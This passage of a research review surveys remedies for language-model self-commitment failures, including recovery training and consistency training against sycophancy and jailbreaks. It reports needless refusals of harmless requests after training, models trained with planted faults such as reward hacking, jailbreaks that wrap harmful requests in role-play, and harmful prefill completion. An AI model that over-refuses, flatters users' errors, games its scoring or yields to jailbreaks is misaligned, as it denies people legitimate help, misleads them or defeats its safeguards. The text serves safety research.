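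Other methods change what the model does when it detects a problem. *Re²* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to restart a solution that looks unpromising. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) teaches a model to mark a step as wrong and write a replacement.

*Self-ReSET* (2026) applies recovery training to safety. It stores unsafe reasoning that the model has produced, starts new attempts from that reasoning and rewards the model for returning to a safe answer. The method is much the same as the one for wrong calculations, but in each case the model practises on the failure that the researchers want to fix.

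### Training with and without a misleading cue

Consistency training teaches a model to respond the same way whether or not a prompt contains a misleading cue. In the Google DeepMind study *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) used it against both agreement with a user's wrong suggestion and jailbreaks, which wrap a harmful request in role-play or other text to get past a model's refusals.

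Irpan and colleagues compared two methods. In one, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), the model first answers a clean prompt, such as a plain exam question. It then learns to give the same answer when the user adds a preference for a wrong option. BCT comes from Chua and colleagues, who had used it to reduce biased reasoning in chains of thought.

Activation consistency training (ACT) works on the model's activations instead of its answers. It reduces the loss

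$$\ell = \operatorname{mean}_{t,l}\left\lVert h_{t,l}(\text{prompt with cue}) - h^{\text{start}}_{t,l}(\text{clean prompt})\right\rVert^2,$$

where $h_{t,l}$ is the list of activations at token $t$ and layer $l$, and "start" marks the model before training. The mean covers only the final stretch of text that the two prompts share.

The researchers tested four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning turned off. The table gives the results for the larger Gemma 3 model and for Gemini. The harmless requests in the table imitate the style of jailbreaks.

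| Model | Measure | Before | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Wrong suggestions resisted | 67.8% | 80.1% | 79.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Jailbreaks that succeeded | 76.4% | 56.3% | 11.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Harmless requests answered | 97.1% | 100% | 89.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Wrong suggestions resisted | 86.0% | 86.7% | 89.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Jailbreaks that succeeded | 67.8% | 52.2% | 2.9% |
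| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Harmless requests answered | 98.1% | 95.2% | 73.1% |

BCT nearly eliminated these jailbreaks in Gemini, but the model then refused more than a quarter of the harmless requests. Milder settings improved safety less but caused fewer needless refusals. The sycophancy training had little effect on general knowledge. Gemini's score on a broad exam fell from 90.3% to 89.1% with BCT and 87.8% with ACT.

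This method acts on a model's sensitivity to prompts, not on its commitment to what it has already written. All the cues were in the user's message, and the model had not yet written anything it could stick to. The sycophancy test measured whether a model adopts a wrong suggestion, not whether it defends the error afterwards, and the jailbreaks did not use prefill. Irpan and colleagues also trained separate models for sycophancy and jailbreaks, so the results don't show whether training against one helps with the other.

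Their analysis also shows that a successful remedy can reveal little about a cause. The two training methods, ACT and BCT, reduced sycophancy about equally but changed a small Gemma model in different ways. BCT pushed the two sets of activations further apart, while ACT pulled them together.

The researchers propose an extension that would address commitment. The model would begin its answer to the jailbreak and, at a random token, switch to the answer it would have given to the clean request. This would combine consistency training with Qi and colleagues' method of training models to refuse partway through an answer.

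Consistency training can also make a fault worse. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) deliberately gave models one of four faults and then applied seven consistency methods, including ACT and BCT. All seven increased sycophancy more often than they reduced it, with reductions in only 12 to 42% of runs, depending on the method. But two of the methods reduced reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in a scoring system, in 80% of runs.

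Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training strengthens faults that are stable across prompts and weakens those that are not. BCT trains the model to reproduce its own answer to the clean prompt, so the model must already behave well when the cue is absent. Irpan and colleagues selected their jailbreak data to meet this condition.

### Agreement between contexts and within one

The consistency that Pres and colleagues want to train is agreement between answers that a model gives separately. For two related prompts $x_1$ and $x_2$, they propose to increase the average of

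$$\phi(x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2), \qquad y_1 \sim p(\cdot \mid x_1), \quad y_2 \sim p(\cdot \mid x_2),$$

where $\phi$ is higher when the answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ fit together. The first answer is not part of the second prompt, so the model can't achieve agreement by copying it.

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 80% of new conversations, with independent errors. Two conversations give the same answer with probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$, and when they do, the answer is right with probability $0.64/0.68$, or 94%. The other 32% of pairs disagree, so one answer must be wrong. If the model instead sees its first answer and always repeats it, the two answers always agree, so comparing them neither exposes errors nor raises the probability that the answer is right above 80%.

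Using separate conversations doesn't expose every error, because a model that has learned a misconception repeats it in each one, as Tran's persistent errors showed. A model trained for agreement between its answers can also avoid contradicting itself by never making a definite claim. Pres and colleagues therefore recommend rewarding helpful and specific answers as well. They don't settle when consistency becomes harmful rigidity.

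### Remedies and failures compared

The table has a row for each remedy and a column for each of the four failures, plus a last column for ordinary errors such as wrong sums. A dash means that none of the studies named so far tested that combination.

| Remedy | Completing a harmful prefill | Defending an adopted error | Justifying an answer already chosen | Persisting in a failing plan | Ordinary errors |
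|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove or shorten earlier output | Helped | Unclear | Little effect | Helped | Helped |
| Present it as someone else's | – | Unclear | – | Unclear | Helped |
| Interrupt the continuation | Helped | Mixed | – | Helped | Helped |
| Reason before committing | – | – | Helped | Mixed | Helped |
| Practise recovery | Helped | – | – | – | Helped |
| Train with and without a cue | – | – | Helped | – | – |

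The evidence is strongest for ordinary errors, which are easy to plant and to score. It is weakest for defending an adopted error, because deleting the conversation also deletes the user's false claims. Evidence on agents is also thin. Sinha and colleagues judged that 20%, 33% and 48% of the annotated failures from three agent benchmarks resembled self-conditioning, but they did not test their remedies on those agents.

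Removing the earlier output and interrupting the model both helped with several failures. This is weak evidence for a common cause, because looking at a problem afresh also helps with unrelated failures, such as when a model has misread the question, made a calculation error or lost track of a long conversation.

Suppose a fresh start would fix two failures with probability 0.9 if they share a cause and 0.8 if they don't. Someone who thought a shared cause as likely as not should then raise its probability from 50% only to

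$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.8} = 0.53.$$

A narrower remedy would be more informative. If training agents to abandon harmful answers also made them quicker to abandon failing plans, it would be much harder to argue that the two failures have separate causes.

### The costs of weaker commitment

Removing a model's earlier output can remove information it needs. In one conversation from *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, a user asked for references and later complained that the second one did not work. A model that can't see its own list can't identify that reference. In an agent's history, the deleted text may include a discovery that took an hour or a restriction the user mentioned only once.

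Reasoning, checking and fresh reviews all take extra computation. Summaries are an exception, because replacing old replies with one-sentence summaries often gave the same quality as keeping the full history, with roughly an eighth of the context.

A model that reconsiders more readily will also give up more correct answers. Let $a$ be the share of first answers that are right, $f$ the chance that a second look fixes a wrong answer, and $s$ the chance that it spoils a right one. The second look changes accuracy by

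$$(1-a)f - as.$$

After training, the model that Kumar and colleagues studied corrected 14.5% of its wrong mathematics answers on a second look and changed 2.3% of its right answers to wrong ones. Because only 60% of its first answers were correct, the second look raised its accuracy. If 90% had been correct, the same rates would have fixed 1.45% of all answers and made 2.1% wrong, lowering its accuracy. A more accurate model therefore has to be more selective when it revises its answers.

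Some commitments are worth protecting. Several agents in the hedge-fund simulation held to their assigned goal when their history showed them pursuing it, and deleting that history might make them easier to divert. *ShallowDefend* relies for safety on the model's commitment to its decision to comply or refuse, which let Ma and colleagues train only the part up to that decision. A general remedy that made models less consistent with their earlier output could weaken this defence.

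### Reviewing an agent's plan in a fresh context

Reviewing an agent's plan in a fresh session can avoid some of these drawbacks if the software passes on the facts without the agent's conclusions. The following procedure adapts Song's protocol, which Song tested on finished work rather than plans. The example is again the agent that blamed an online shop's cache for a failing price test.

1. Decide in advance when to stop for a review, such as after the third failed fix or before any action that the agent can't undo. If the agent chooses the moment, its attachment to the plan may delay the review.
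2. Open a new session and give it the original request, every restriction, the code as it was before the agent's edits, and the raw test results. "Failed in 6 of 20 runs" belongs there, but "cache bug mostly fixed" does not. Hold back the agent's plan and its list of attempted fixes.
3. Ask for several possible causes and an experiment that would tell them apart. Only then show the plan and the attempted fixes, without naming an author, and ask for the evidence on both sides. A request to find the mistake would invite the model to invent one.
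4. Run the experiment. Here that means running the price test ten times on the original code with no other tests. If the cache were to blame, the test would still fail in 30% of runs, and the chance of ten passes in a row would be $0.7^{10}$, or 2.8%. Ten passes would therefore count strongly against the cache and point to interference from another test.
5. If the result counts against the plan, start the work again in a new context with the original goal, the restrictions, the test results and a list of what has already failed. In the old conversation, the agent would have its cache theory in front of it again. If the result supports the plan, let the agent carry on.
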